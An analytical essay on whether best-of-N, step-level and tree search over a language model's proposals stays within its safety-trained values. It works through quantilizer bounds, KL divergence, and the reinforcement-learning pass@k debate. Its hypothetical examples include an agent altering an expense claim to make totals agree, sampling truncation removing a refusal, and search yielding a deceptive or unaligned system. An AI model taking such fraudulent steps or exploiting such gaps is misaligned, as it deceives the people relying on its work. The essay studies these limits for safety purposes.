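# Whether searching over a language model's own proposals keeps an AI system within its trained values

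## How a search over a language model's proposals works

Many AI systems call a language model several times to generate candidate answers or next actions, and a separate component scores the candidates and picks one. Researchers call this search, and describe it as a use of test-time compute because the extra computation happens while the system works on a task rather than during training. These systems solve mathematics problems, write software, and operate websites and office programs.

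Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful actions. According to the confinement argument, a search that only picks from such a model's own proposals cannot do anything the model would not do. Whether this is true depends a good deal on how the search works, particularly how it generates proposals and what it does with the ones it rejects.

The *proposer* is the language model that generates the candidate steps or answers. The *evaluator* scores them. It can be a reward model (a network that predicts human ratings), an estimate of how close the task is to completion, software tests, or another language model. Often it is the proposer itself with a different prompt.

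### From text prediction to proposals

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials turns the logits into probabilities. A sampler draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. The same calculation gives a probability to every instruction the model could write to a computer, such as a click on a particular button. The probabilities of all possible outputs, before anything selects among them, form the *base distribution*. Its *support* is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. Because an exponential is never exactly zero, the support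 of an unmodified model includes practically every string of tokens, even harmful ones, though most strings have a tiny probability.

*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of generation methods, describes two common settings that alter the base distribution. One is temperature, which divides every logit by a constant τ. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some point, with probabilities of 99% and 1%. At τ = 0.5 the less likely token falls to about 0.01%, and at τ = 2 it rises to about 9%. As τ approaches zero, the model always writes its most probable token. Every candidate would then be the same and a search would be pointless, so search systems usually sample at a temperature well above zero.

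The other setting, truncation, removes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. With p = 0.95, the 1% token in the example drops to zero. Truncation therefore shrinks the support, but it removes tokens without regard to what the resulting action would do. A command that deletes the wrong folder may differ from the right command by one folder name, and if the model gives the wrong name a 20% chance, top-p sampling with p = 0.95 keeps it.

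Safety training changes the base distribution at its source. In a standard form of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train the model to earn a high score from a reward model while paying a penalty for moving away from the distribution it had before. Welleck and colleagues give the solution that this objective has in theory:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

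Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The formula multiplies the old probabilities, so with finite rewards and a β above zero, it never reduces any of them to zero. If the earlier model proposes an unacceptable continuation 10% of the time, and that continuation's reward is 5β lower than the alternative's, training cuts its share to about 0.07%, or roughly one time in 1,300. Real training only approximates this solution, so the actual frequencies have to be measured. A proposer's *trained dispositions* are the tendencies to act or refuse that training has given it, and they show in how often it proposes each kind of step.

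### Choosing among whole answers

The simplest search is *best-of-N*. The proposer generates N complete outputs, the evaluator scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring output. The method comes from sentence parsing and long predates today's language models. A recent example is the mathematics test in *GPRM* (2026), in which a model writes eight full solutions to each problem and the system keeps the one that a reward model rates highest.

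For an agent that acts on a computer, a complete output is a *trajectory*, the sequence of steps and observations in one task. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) ran an agent ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs on a Linux desktop. One model summarized what the agent did and what changed on the screen in each run, and another compared the ten summaries and chose the best run. With GPT-5 as the proposer, the success rate rose from 62.6% for a single run to 69.9%. A mix of five runs from GPT-5 and five from Claude Opus 4.5 reached 72.6%, slightly above the human success rate of 72.36%.

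The nine losing runs have already taken place by the time the evaluator chooses. On a benchmark, they only use computation, because each run can have its own copy of the desktop. But on a live account, an email from a losing run would still have gone out.

### Choosing at every step

In *step-level selection*, the system chooses among candidates at each step of the task. The proposer writes N candidates for the next step only, the evaluator picks one, and the system carries it out. The proposer then sees the result and writes N candidates for the following step. The rejected candidates have no effect on the environment.

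*GTA1* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) relies on that property because actions in a graphical interface often have irreversible effects, so an agent cannot simply try out whole sequences in advance. Its planner proposes several actions, and a judge model, which may be the planner itself, selects among them. Yang, Li and colleagues tested 1, 8, 16 and 32 proposals per step. In one comparison on OSWorld with a limit of 100 steps, using eight proposals per step instead of one raised success from 43.4% to 45.2%. The gain was modest, perhaps because, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue, choosing step by step commits the agent to its current plan even when an easier route existed from the start.

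An evaluator can choose among proposals without measuring their quality. The software agent in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) samples 16 candidate actions at each step and compares their numerical fingerprints. When at least two candidates would write to a file, it favours agreement among them; otherwise it favours a candidate that differs from what the agent has recently done. An evaluator can also take later steps into account. In a second procedure from *GPRM*, the proposer completes the solution from each of eight candidate steps, the reward model judges each step together with its continuation, and the system keeps one step and discards the continuations. This is possible in mathematics because an abandoned line of reasoning has no effect outside the text.

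### Tree search with backtracking

*Tree search* keeps some of the candidates it did not choose, so that the system can return to them if the chosen one turns out poorly. In most such systems, according to the overview in *TreeFlex* (2026), the language model generates the proposals and usually scores them, while a fixed procedure determines where to search next.

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, built an early version for web sites. The proposer was GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time. At each page it received the task, a screenshot with numbered elements and a text description of those elements, and produced 20 outputs at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95. The program kept the five most frequent actions among these outputs, carried out each one and put the resulting pages in a queue, ranked by the score of the page they came from. It then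 took the top page from the queue, scored it and branched again. The search went at most five actions deep and scored at most 20 pages. After 20 pages, or once a page scored high enough to count as success, the agent went to the highest-scoring page. To move between branches, it reset the web site and replayed the actions that led to the next page.

GPT-4o was also the evaluator. Given a prompt with the task, the screenshots and the earlier actions, it judged whether the agent had succeeded (1), had failed (0), or was on the way to success (0.5). The score was the average of 20 such answers.

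This design eliminates candidates at two points. It first keeps only the five most frequent actions, regardless of how the others would have scored. An action that appears once in 20 samples therefore gets a branch only if fewer than five others outrank it, whereas in plain best-of-N, which has no such filter, it can still win. The search then eliminates candidates by score, after the agent has tried them on the site. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that some actions, such as placing an order in an online shop, are hard to undo, and suggest a classifier or fixed rules to block destructive actions before the search reaches them. How much this matters depends on the task. Li (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, classes the steps of a written chain of reasoning as reversible, those of a conversation with a person as irreversible, and those of web navigation as "maybe".

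Search raised success from 18.9% to 26.4% on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, a benchmark of realistic web sites with images, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the text-based WebArena. On 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks, success was 24.5% without search, 32.0% when search could score up to five pages, and 37.0% when it could score up to 20. With the 20-page limit, replacing the GPT-4o evaluator with a weaker model lowered success to 30.0%, and replacing it with the benchmark's answer key raised it to 43.5%. The proposer was the same throughout, so much of the system's success depended on the evaluator.

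These scores are now out of date, but the design is still in use. Tang, Chen and Lan (2026), in *Agent Alpha*, use Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play Go. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual cycle for language agents. The program moves down the existing tree, and at each fork it favors branches with a high average score, with a bonus for those it has seldom visited. At the end of the path it samples several new actions from the model, plays each one forward, and passes the results back up to every earlier fork. After a fixed number of rounds, it takes whichever first action it has visited most.

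Agent Alpha departs from this recipe in ways that affect the confinement argument. GPT-5.2 proposes up to five actions at each new point, and the program rejects any that duplicate an earlier one. If both come up, an action the model would write 90% of the time and one it would write 1% of the time therefore enter the comparison on equal terms. The model also receives a reflection on branches the search has already explored, so later proposals depend on earlier scores, and formulas for N independent draws fit only approximately. The evaluator compares the candidates side by side after seeing the result of each. A branch takes on the best score found anywhere below it, so one high score, even a mistaken one, can raise the score of the whole branch. In tests with the smaller GPT-5 mini, using the average instead of the best score cut success from 64.27% to 45.42%.

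Agent Alpha completed 77.29% of OSWorld tasks using GPT-5.2 and up to 20 rounds of search. Better training can quickly narrow such a lead. In July 2026, a model with only nine billion parameters reached 68.7% on the same benchmark after the reinforcement learning described in *SCALECUA* (2026). GPT-5 had needed ten runs and a judge to reach a similar score.

### Notation, and an office task

Let N be the number of candidates per decision, T the number of steps in a task, and ε the chance that a proposal drawn from the base distribution is unacceptable, meaning a step that safety training was supposed to prevent. Treating ε as a constant is a simplification, because it varies between situations.

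The simplest case is one decision with N candidates. A longer case is an office task with T = 20 steps and N = 16 candidates per step. An agent has to reconcile a department's expense claims with its bank statement and send a summary to the finance team. It opens files, matches entries, queries the ones that do not match, and writes the message. At each step the proposer offers 16 candidates and the evaluator picks one, so the agent carries out 20 of 320 proposals. Altering the amount on a claim to make the totals agree would be one unacceptable step. These numbers are realistic, since published agents have sampled 16 candidates per step and OSWorld tests commonly allow between 15 and 100 steps.

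Two quantities measure how far selection moves a system from its base distribution. The *probability ratio* of an output is its probability after selection divided by its probability before. The *KL divergence* is the average logarithm of that ratio over outputs drawn from the selected distribution, and it is zero when selection changes nothing.

Suppose a single decision has two possible outcomes, and the unacceptable one has a base probability of ε = 1%. Selection raises it to 4%. Its probability ratio is 4, and that of the acceptable outcome is 0.96 / 0.99, or about 0.97. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is

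0.04 × ln 4 + 0.96 × ln(0.96 / 0.99) ≈ 0.026

If the unacceptable outcome instead starts at 0.01% and rises to 1%, its ratio is 100, twenty-five times as large as before, but the KL divergence is only about 0.036. The KL divergence is an average that gives little weight to an outcome that remains rare after selection, even if its probability has risen sharply. A small KL divergence can therefore occur alongside a large increase in a rare kind of harm. A cap on the ratio itself would rule out such an increase. A quantilizer provides such a cap by choosing at random among the top-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution.

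## The argument that the proposer keeps the search within its trained values

A quantilizer is only as safe as the distribution it draws from, and some writers on AI safety have suggested a language model for that role. Developers can train a model to behave acceptably and then draw as many candidates from it as they need. The confinement argument applies the same idea to search in general. Spelled out, it has four premises:

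1. Safety training makes unacceptable proposals rare.
2. The search picks only from the proposals.
3. What the proposer rarely proposes, the search rarely picks.
4. If every step is acceptable, so is the outcome.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that the search rarely takes an unacceptable step. Premise 4 extends this conclusion to the result of the whole task.

### Which premises are true by definition

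Only premise 2 is true by definition. The argument covers only searches that pick one of the proposer's candidates and carry it out unchanged, so it excludes systems that merge or rewrite candidates. But premise 2 doesn't specify what the proposer reads before it writes. In Agent Alpha, the tree search described above, the proposer receives a reflection on branches that the search has already explored. It still writes every candidate, but in response to text that its safety tests may never have included.

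Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and measurements support it only under the conditions tested. A model that rarely proposes a harmful step at a low temperature may propose one more often at the temperature a search uses.

Premise 3 is partly arithmetic and partly empirical. The evaluator can pick an unacceptable step only if the proposer writes one, so with 16 independent candidates the search picks such a step at most 16 times as often as the proposer writes it. The actual figure can be anywhere from zero to that limit, depending on the evaluator, so it has to be measured.

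Whether premise 4 is true by definition depends on what "acceptable" means. If a reviewer judges each step by itself, whether acceptable steps always add up to an acceptable outcome depends on the task, and they may not. If a step is acceptable only when it does not contribute to a bad outcome, premise 4 is true by definition, but premise 1 becomes much harder to support. It now claims that safety training has made all steps that could contribute to later harm rare, including those that a human rater or a reward model would rate as harmless.

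### Three versions of the conclusion

The claim that a search "can only do what the model would do" may mean several things. In the *possibility version*, the search can pick only outputs that the model can produce. In the *frequency version*, it rarely picks outputs that the model rarely produces. In the *endorsement version*, it picks only outputs that the model would approve of.

The possibility version needs only premise 2, so it is certainly true, but it rules out almost nothing. Without truncation, a safety-trained model has practically every string of tokens in its support, as do the same model before safety training and a program that picks tokens at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the random program writes any particular 50-token command with a probability of 10⁻²⁵⁰, which is tiny but not zero. Because the guarantee applies equally to the random program, it cannot come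 from safety training.

Truncation removes tokens according to their probability, not the values they reflect, so it can make harmful behavior more likely as well as less likely. Suppose the next token decides whether the proposer declines a harmful request or complies, and the system uses top-p sampling with p = 0.95. If the proposer has a 96% probability of declining, truncation removes the other token and the proposer always declines. At 90%, truncation keeps both tokens. If an unusual prompt has lowered the probability of declining to 4%, truncation removes the refusal and the proposer always complies. A developer can restrict the proposer's possible outputs in a way that does reflect values, for instance by allowing only commands from an approved list, but the protection then comes from whoever wrote the list.

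Writing a candidate and approving of it are separate operations, which is a problem for the endorsement version of the argument, the one most people would probably like to be true. A proposer that alters an expense claim in one draw out of 200 might well describe the alteration as fraud if someone showed it the candidate and asked, but sampling doesn't include that question. A developer can add the question as a check on the chosen step, but then the check provides the protection, and would do so whichever model had written the candidates. It also helps little that the evaluator is often the same model as the proposer. In the web agent of Koh and colleagues, GPT-4o judged whether the agent was on its way to success, not whether its actions were acceptable.

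That leaves the frequency version, which relies on premises 1 to 3. It makes a claim that could turn out to be false and would be useful if true.

### What a model can produce and what it would produce

The frequency version of the argument depends on what a model *would* produce rather than what it *can* produce. For a system that samples, the difference depends largely on the number of samples, because an output that is unlikely in any one sample can become likely to appear at least once across many.

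Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, offer a way to measure it. They say that a question belongs to a model's *empirical support* if at least one of n sampled answers passes an automatic check. If a single answer passes with probability s, the question enters this set with probability

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

The same formula applies to an unwanted output. If its probability is 1 in 10,000 per sample, it appears at least once in about 0.16% of searches with 16 candidates and about 56% of searches with 8,192. Two testers who drew 16 and 8,192 samples could therefore reach opposite conclusions about what the model would do. A tester's claim that the model would not do something means only that the model did not do it in about as many attempts as the tester made.

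A recent dispute about mathematical reasoning gives an idea of how large the gap between "can" and "would" may be. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to write solutions it could already produce. In RLVR, a program checks a model's answers to mathematics or coding problems, and training reinforces the answers that pass. In this literature, the "base model" is the model before RLVR.

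The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. This equals the accuracy of best-of-N when N = k and the evaluator never makes a mistake. Pass@k therefore also shows how well an ideal search can find correct answers that the model rarely produces.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR, on mathematics, code and problems with images. They typically drew between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of training problems, 450 steps of RLVR raised a 7B model's accuracy on a single attempt from 9.9% to 42.5%, but the share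 of problems it solved within 256 attempts fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest, the base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's solutions were already present in the base model's distribution, and that RLVR had mainly made them more likely.

They caution that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, so the result is interesting only because it appears at realistic values such as 128 or 1,024. Distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did lift performance above the base model at every k they tested. They also leave open whether RLVR on a much larger scale would go further.

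Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. They count an answer only if the reasoning behind it is also correct. By this measure, a 32B model trained with RLVR stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning, and Wen and colleagues checked its reliability by hand. Guessing probably explains some, but not all, of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues had read the reasoning for the hardest problems that their base model solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and 5 of 6 contest problems. They saw the same pattern in code, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

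After training, a model can solve some new questions and fail on others that it used to solve, and a total shows only the net change. Wu and colleagues compared models question by question and found that a 1.5B model given unusually long RLVR solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. In a graph-coloring task, an earlier version of the trained model was right 96% of the time with one attempt and the base model 12% of the time, yet both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. Wu and colleagues caution that the set of solved questions changes somewhat each time the models are sampled, and that with thousands of attempts, even a few errors by the checker can be mistaken for new solutions.

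The evidence for new abilities has a similar weakness. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during RLVR, although others stopped being solvable as training continued. But at the 95% confidence level, 256 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2% per attempt, so the base model may already have been able to solve these problems.

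The claim that base models overtake trained ones has weaknesses too. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested nine public models with stricter statistics, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one trained model led its base model early and fell behind later. That result was narrow, and it was no longer significant once Yang corrected for the number of tests. The limit on answer length was part of the problem. A limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of one base model's answers, which then counted as wrong. On 1,060 new problems with a more generous limit, two 1.5B models fell behind their base model at large k, while two 7B models showed no clear loss. Yang also warns that the tests can easily miss a small effect. For one of the models, a test with 1,000 problems and 256 answers per problem had only a 21% chance of detecting the loss.

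*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) contains a theorem meant to reconcile the two sides. Under its assumptions, the base model overtakes the trained one if and only if the losses from training extend into the hardest problems.

Yang also found that RLVR can have very different effects on outputs that were equally rare before training. A base model solved each of two contest problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RLVR, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none, because it had settled on a wrong answer. This matters for premise 1. If safety training is similarly uneven, a low average rate of unacceptable proposals could conceal some kinds of harmful step that training did not reduce or even made more common. The experiment involved no harmful requests, so this is an extrapolation.

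### The dispute over sampling

Other researchers have asked whether better sampling could replace this training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a method that raises the base model's probability for each whole answer to a power greater than one, so that likely answers become even more likely. The method uses no training or outside evaluator, and with one attempt it performed about as well as a model trained with reinforcement learning. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) later reported that the method improves on lowering the temperature only when the base model already suits the task reasonably well.

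Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found no consistent benefit from this kind of sampling on 120 AIME problems, where RLVR had raised the accuracy of a 4B model from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write each answer and inserted the trained model's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's. The inserted tokens made up only about 4% of the text, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain from RLVR. Just making the base model begin with the word "Alright" achieved 35% of the gain.

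This result counts against the view that a system will behave like the model that writes its text. The base model wrote about 96% of the tokens, yet the answers were nearly twice as long as its usual ones and almost as accurate as the trained model's. Each inserted token became part of the text that the base model continued from, so a few insertions affected everything after them. The comparison with search is imperfect, because the inserted tokens came from a second model, whereas an evaluator can only choose among candidates that the proposer has written. But an evaluator that chooses at each step also determines what text the proposer continues from.

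Whatever RLVR adds, these experiments consistently show that repeated sampling turns up correct answers that a model usually fails to give. They don't show that it turns up harmful steps just as readily. Correct answers to contest problems are rare because the problems are hard, whereas a safety-trained model can usually write a harmful step but rarely does because of its training. The experiments also used an answer key to recognize success, so they show what a search could find if its evaluator selected for exactly that. The frequency version of the argument therefore can't rest only on a low rate of harmful steps per attempt. It must also account for how many candidates the search will draw and which ones its evaluator will score highly.

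### Who makes the argument, and how far they trust it

The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, which builds on a paper by Jessica Taylor, describes how a language model might supply the trusted distribution. A developer trains the model on human writing, prompts it to describe how a good person would accomplish a task, draws several descriptions and returns the best one. With a single draw, the system is about as safe and as capable as a randomly chosen good person. With more draws, it returns outputs that are less likely under the trusted distribution. These might be the plans of a person more capable than anyone alive, or of a deceptive AI pretending to be such a person. The author is therefore skeptical, and thinks the method gains power only by losing safety. Each further improvement also requires many more samples.

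One commenter on the post defends the idea on different grounds. The commenter says quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that have no such model, and that they can be if the training data are safe and the task does not require heavy filtering. The commenter worries less about the filtering than about whether the data were safe, which is a doubt about premise 1 of the confinement argument.

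People who propose using a language model have different models in mind. In another online discussion, a contributor suggests training a policy that one believes to be safe, such as a language model, and then either choosing at random among its best-scoring outputs or taking the best of N. A second contributor would trust the model before any reinforcement learning, when it still predicts what people would write. This is nearly the opposite of the confinement argument, which relies on safety training, often by reinforcement learning, to make the proposer trustworthy. The second contributor also warns that the guarantee can fail when an agent quantilizes many separate episodes whose effects are correlated, and expects such a system to perform too poorly for practical use.

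Perhaps the most intuitive case for confinement is a comparison with a clone. A forum writer thinks that an exact copy of a person's mind would be aligned with that person under any sensible definition of "aligned", and that the same should then go for an agent that quantilizes over what the person would do. But the writer allows that confidence should decline the harder the agent quantilizes, and does not personally accept the quantilization picture. The other participant in the exchange accepts that picture for a slightly "lucky" imitation of a person. This participant says that pushing the method further would produce an unaligned intelligence that picks human-like behaviors because they serve its purposes, and that repeated selection at each step might produce one quickly.

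A broader defense of language-model agents starts from the fact that these models learn to imitate people. One forum essay argues that human psychology therefore helps predict how such agents behave, and that developers can influence them with words, much as they would a person. The essay adds that people are not aligned with one another either, as the record of autocrats shows, so an agent that resembles a person is not yet safe to entrust with great power. Its argument is also about the model, and does not show that the model's character survives a search. Another writer designed an agent that runs a tree search over the possible messages of a language model trained only to predict text, and describes the agent as roughly a maximizer of the score its user gives it. On that view, the agent gets its goal from the evaluator and its knowledge from the language model, although the writer is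 unsure how the model's own properties would affect the goal.

The most direct objection comes from a commenter who argues that more planning can carry a system arbitrarily far from its starting policy. The commenter's example is AlphaZero, which began by playing Go at random and reached superhuman strength through search. The comment responds to someone who denies that agents would go that far, because searching takes a lot of computation and agents will do only as much as they need to perform well. The commenter accepts this limit but says that agents will search up to it, and that smarter systems with more computing power will find more searching worthwhile.

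AlphaZero differs from a language-model search in two ways. Its training repeatedly turned search results into a new policy, while the confinement argument assumes a fixed proposer. Its search could also consider any legal move, while a language-model search can choose only from the candidates the proposer wrote. With 16 candidates and a fixed proposer, a single decision cannot move arbitrarily far from what the proposer would usually write. But this limit loosens as the number of candidates grows, because the proposer gives some probability to practically every possible output. Another participant in the same discussion imagines a hospital administrator built on this kind of planning, which might adopt radically new policies. Its plans could still count as close to the original model by a measure that the planning procedure defines, but that measure would no longer reflect how much the plans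 differed from what a person would have done.

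## What a quantilizer guarantees and what best-of-N keeps of it

For a single decision, there is a provable limit on how much selection can raise the probability of a bad step. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) derived this limit for quantilizers in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). Almost the same limit applies to best-of-N, although it selects a step differently.

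Taylor was concerned about agents that maximize an incomplete goal. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead draws from a trusted distribution, which might consist of the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them.

### Taylor's definition

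A q-quantilizer ranks all actions by score and keeps the best ones until their combined base probability reaches q. It then draws one of them in proportion to its base probability. If an action straddles the cutoff, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts. At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer, always taking the top-scoring action in the base distribution's support.

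Consider one step of the office task, in which an expense claim does not match the bank statement. Suppose the proposer has four possible actions, and the evaluator mostly rewards totals that agree:

| Action | Score | Base distribution | 0.1-quantilizer | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the claim | 9 | 1% | 10% | 9.6% |
| Search for a second receipt | 8 | 9% | 90% | 55.6% |
| Flag the claim for review | 6 | 30% | 0% | 34.3% |
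| Email the claimant | 5 | 60% | 0% | 0.6% |

The top two actions have a combined base probability of 10%, so the 0.1-quantilizer keeps those two and divides their probabilities by 0.1. A maximizer would alter the claim every time, while the quantilizer alters it one time in ten, still ten times as often as the proposer would without selection.

### The limit on hidden cost

Ten is the most that a 0.1-quantilizer can multiply the probability of any action. An action entirely above the cutoff has its base probability divided by q, one at the cutoff gets less than that, and one below gets nothing. If D(a) is the base probability of action a and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then for every action

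Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

The *hidden cost* of an action is the harm it does that the score leaves out. Call it c(a), and suppose for now that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected hidden cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost under the base distribution

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most 10 times the expected hidden harm of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If altering a claim does 1,000 units of harm and the other three actions do none, the base distribution causes 10 units on average and the 0.1-quantilizer causes 100, exactly its limit.

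The designers need to know that actions drawn from the base distribution do little harm on average, but not which actions are harmful, because the inequality holds for every possible assignment of harm to actions.

### Why no other strategy does better

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected score among strategies that, whatever the hidden costs are, keep the expected cost within 1/q times that of the base distribution.

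A strategy that respects the limit can give no action more than 1/q times its base probability, because the limit would fail if all the harm came from an action above that cap. The q-quantilizer gets the highest expected score under this cap by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

The proof also explains why a quantilizer picks at random. An agent that always took the action at the 95th percentile would avoid extremes, but if that action had a base probability of 1 in 10,000, the agent would make it 10,000 times likelier, and it could be the harmful one. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes the same objection to agents that maximize a weighted sum of score and similarity to human behavior, because they too can settle on a single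 action, and then there may be no limit to the harm.

### The conditions on the guarantee

The guarantee is useful only if premise 1 of the confinement argument holds. If the proposer's actions are harmful on average, limiting expected harm to ten times that average does not make the system safe.

The theorem also requires that hidden cost is never strongly negative, meaning that actions don't have large benefits that the score leaves out. Suppose half of the usual actions do 100 units of unseen good and the other half do 100 units of unseen harm. The average hidden cost of the base distribution is then zero, and so is the theorem's bound for a 0.5-quantilizer, which is twice that average. But if the score favors the harmful half, the quantilizer incurs a cost of 100. According to MIRI, Taylor acknowledged that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low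 value, and in repeated games, where an agent quantilizes many decisions separately.

Carey works out what happens if unseen benefits exist but are limited. If no action has a hidden cost below −b, and the base distribution's expected hidden cost is at most k, then the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most

k/q + b(1 − q)/q

With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the limit is 10 if there are no unseen benefits, 19 if they can reach 1, and 910 if they can reach 100. Reconciling expense claims probably fits the theorem well, because an agent can do a lot of unseen damage in that job but little unseen good. Running a research program may fit it badly.

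Other assumptions favor other strategies. If unseen benefits can be arbitrarily large but unseen harm has a limit, Carey shows that either maximizing the score or imitating the base distribution gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. If both can be arbitrarily large, only imitation gives any guarantee.

Even when the conditions hold, the designers have to choose q. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 over the base distribution, and hidden cost averages 1 point. The quantilizer's average score is then 100 − 50q and its average hidden cost is at most 1/q, so its guaranteed average value is 100 − 50q − 1/q. Imitation (q = 1) guarantees 49 points. The guarantee rises to about 86 at q = 0.14 but falls to −0.5 at q = 0.01, because the average hidden cost could be as high as 100 points while the average score is only 99.5.

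### The same limit for best-of-N

A best-of-N system always picks the highest-scoring candidate, but it avoids the problem of settling on a single action because it samples the candidates at random.

Take any set of outputs, such as all the unacceptable ones, and let ε be its combined base probability. The system can return an output from this set only if it draws one. For independent draws, the formula for repeated sampling gives the probability of that:

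1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ Nε

Best-of-N can make an event at most N times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The same bound applies to expected hidden cost, provided the cost is never negative. The chosen candidate's cost is at most the total cost of all N candidates, and this total averages N times the base distribution's expected cost. In this respect, best-of-N resembles a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

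Neither argument uses any property of the evaluator, so the limit holds even if an attacker designed it. The evaluator only determines how close the system comes to the limit. The argument from total cost also allows correlated candidates, as long as each one, taken by itself, follows the base distribution. Agent Alpha does not meet this condition, because its reflections change the prompt for later candidates. A search that discards duplicates and redraws meets it only if N includes the discarded draws.

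Suppose a proposer writes an unacceptable answer once in 100,000 draws, and the system draws 100 candidates. The probability that the system returns an unacceptable answer is at most 100 × 0.00001, or 0.1%, which is one decision in 1,000. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much harm such an answer would do and how many decisions the system makes.

### How best-of-N redistributes probability

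Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution, assuming independent draws and no tied scores. Let F be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than a given output, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N returns that output with probability

Fᴺ − (F⁻)ᴺ

In the expense example, a draw scores no higher than "flag the claim" 90% of the time and strictly lower 60% of the time. With ten candidates, the system therefore flags the claim with probability 0.9¹⁰ − 0.6¹⁰, or 34.3%.

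*BOND* (2024) splits the formula into the base probability and two factors. One factor is a penalty that grows exponentially with N for outputs that score below others. The other allows for the chance of drawing the same output more than once. When every single output is very improbable, as with long texts, repeats practically never happen and this factor equals N. The probability ratio of an output then depends only on its rank. If a fraction u of the base distribution scores lower, the ratio is

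N × uᴺ⁻¹

With 100 candidates, the ratio is 100 at the top of the ranking, 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.62 at the 95th. Best-of-100 therefore makes an output more likely only if it ranks in roughly the top 4.5%, and it almost never returns one from the lower half. An unacceptable output becomes nearly N times as likely only if the evaluator ranks it near the very top.

### What the KL divergence adds

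Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs gives the KL divergence. The average of ln u over those outputs is −1/N, so the result is

ln N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 100 this is 4.605 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which researchers have often treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is close to exact when N² times the probability of the most likely output is much smaller than one. With 100 candidates, every output needs a probability well below 1 in 10,000. Long written answers usually meet this condition, but a choice among a few buttons doesn't. If a model has only two possible outputs with equal probabilities, the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. In the expense example with ten candidates, the formula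 gives 1.40 nats and the true value is about 1.25.

Suppose the formula is accurate, but a developer knows only that selection moved the system by a KL divergence of at most 3.6 nats. An event with a base probability of 1 in 100,000 could then have a probability of up to about 37% after selection. If the developer also knows that the system picked one of 100 candidates, the upper limit falls to 0.1%. Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning often control its KL divergence from the original model, but this alone gives a much weaker assurance about rare events than best-of-N does.

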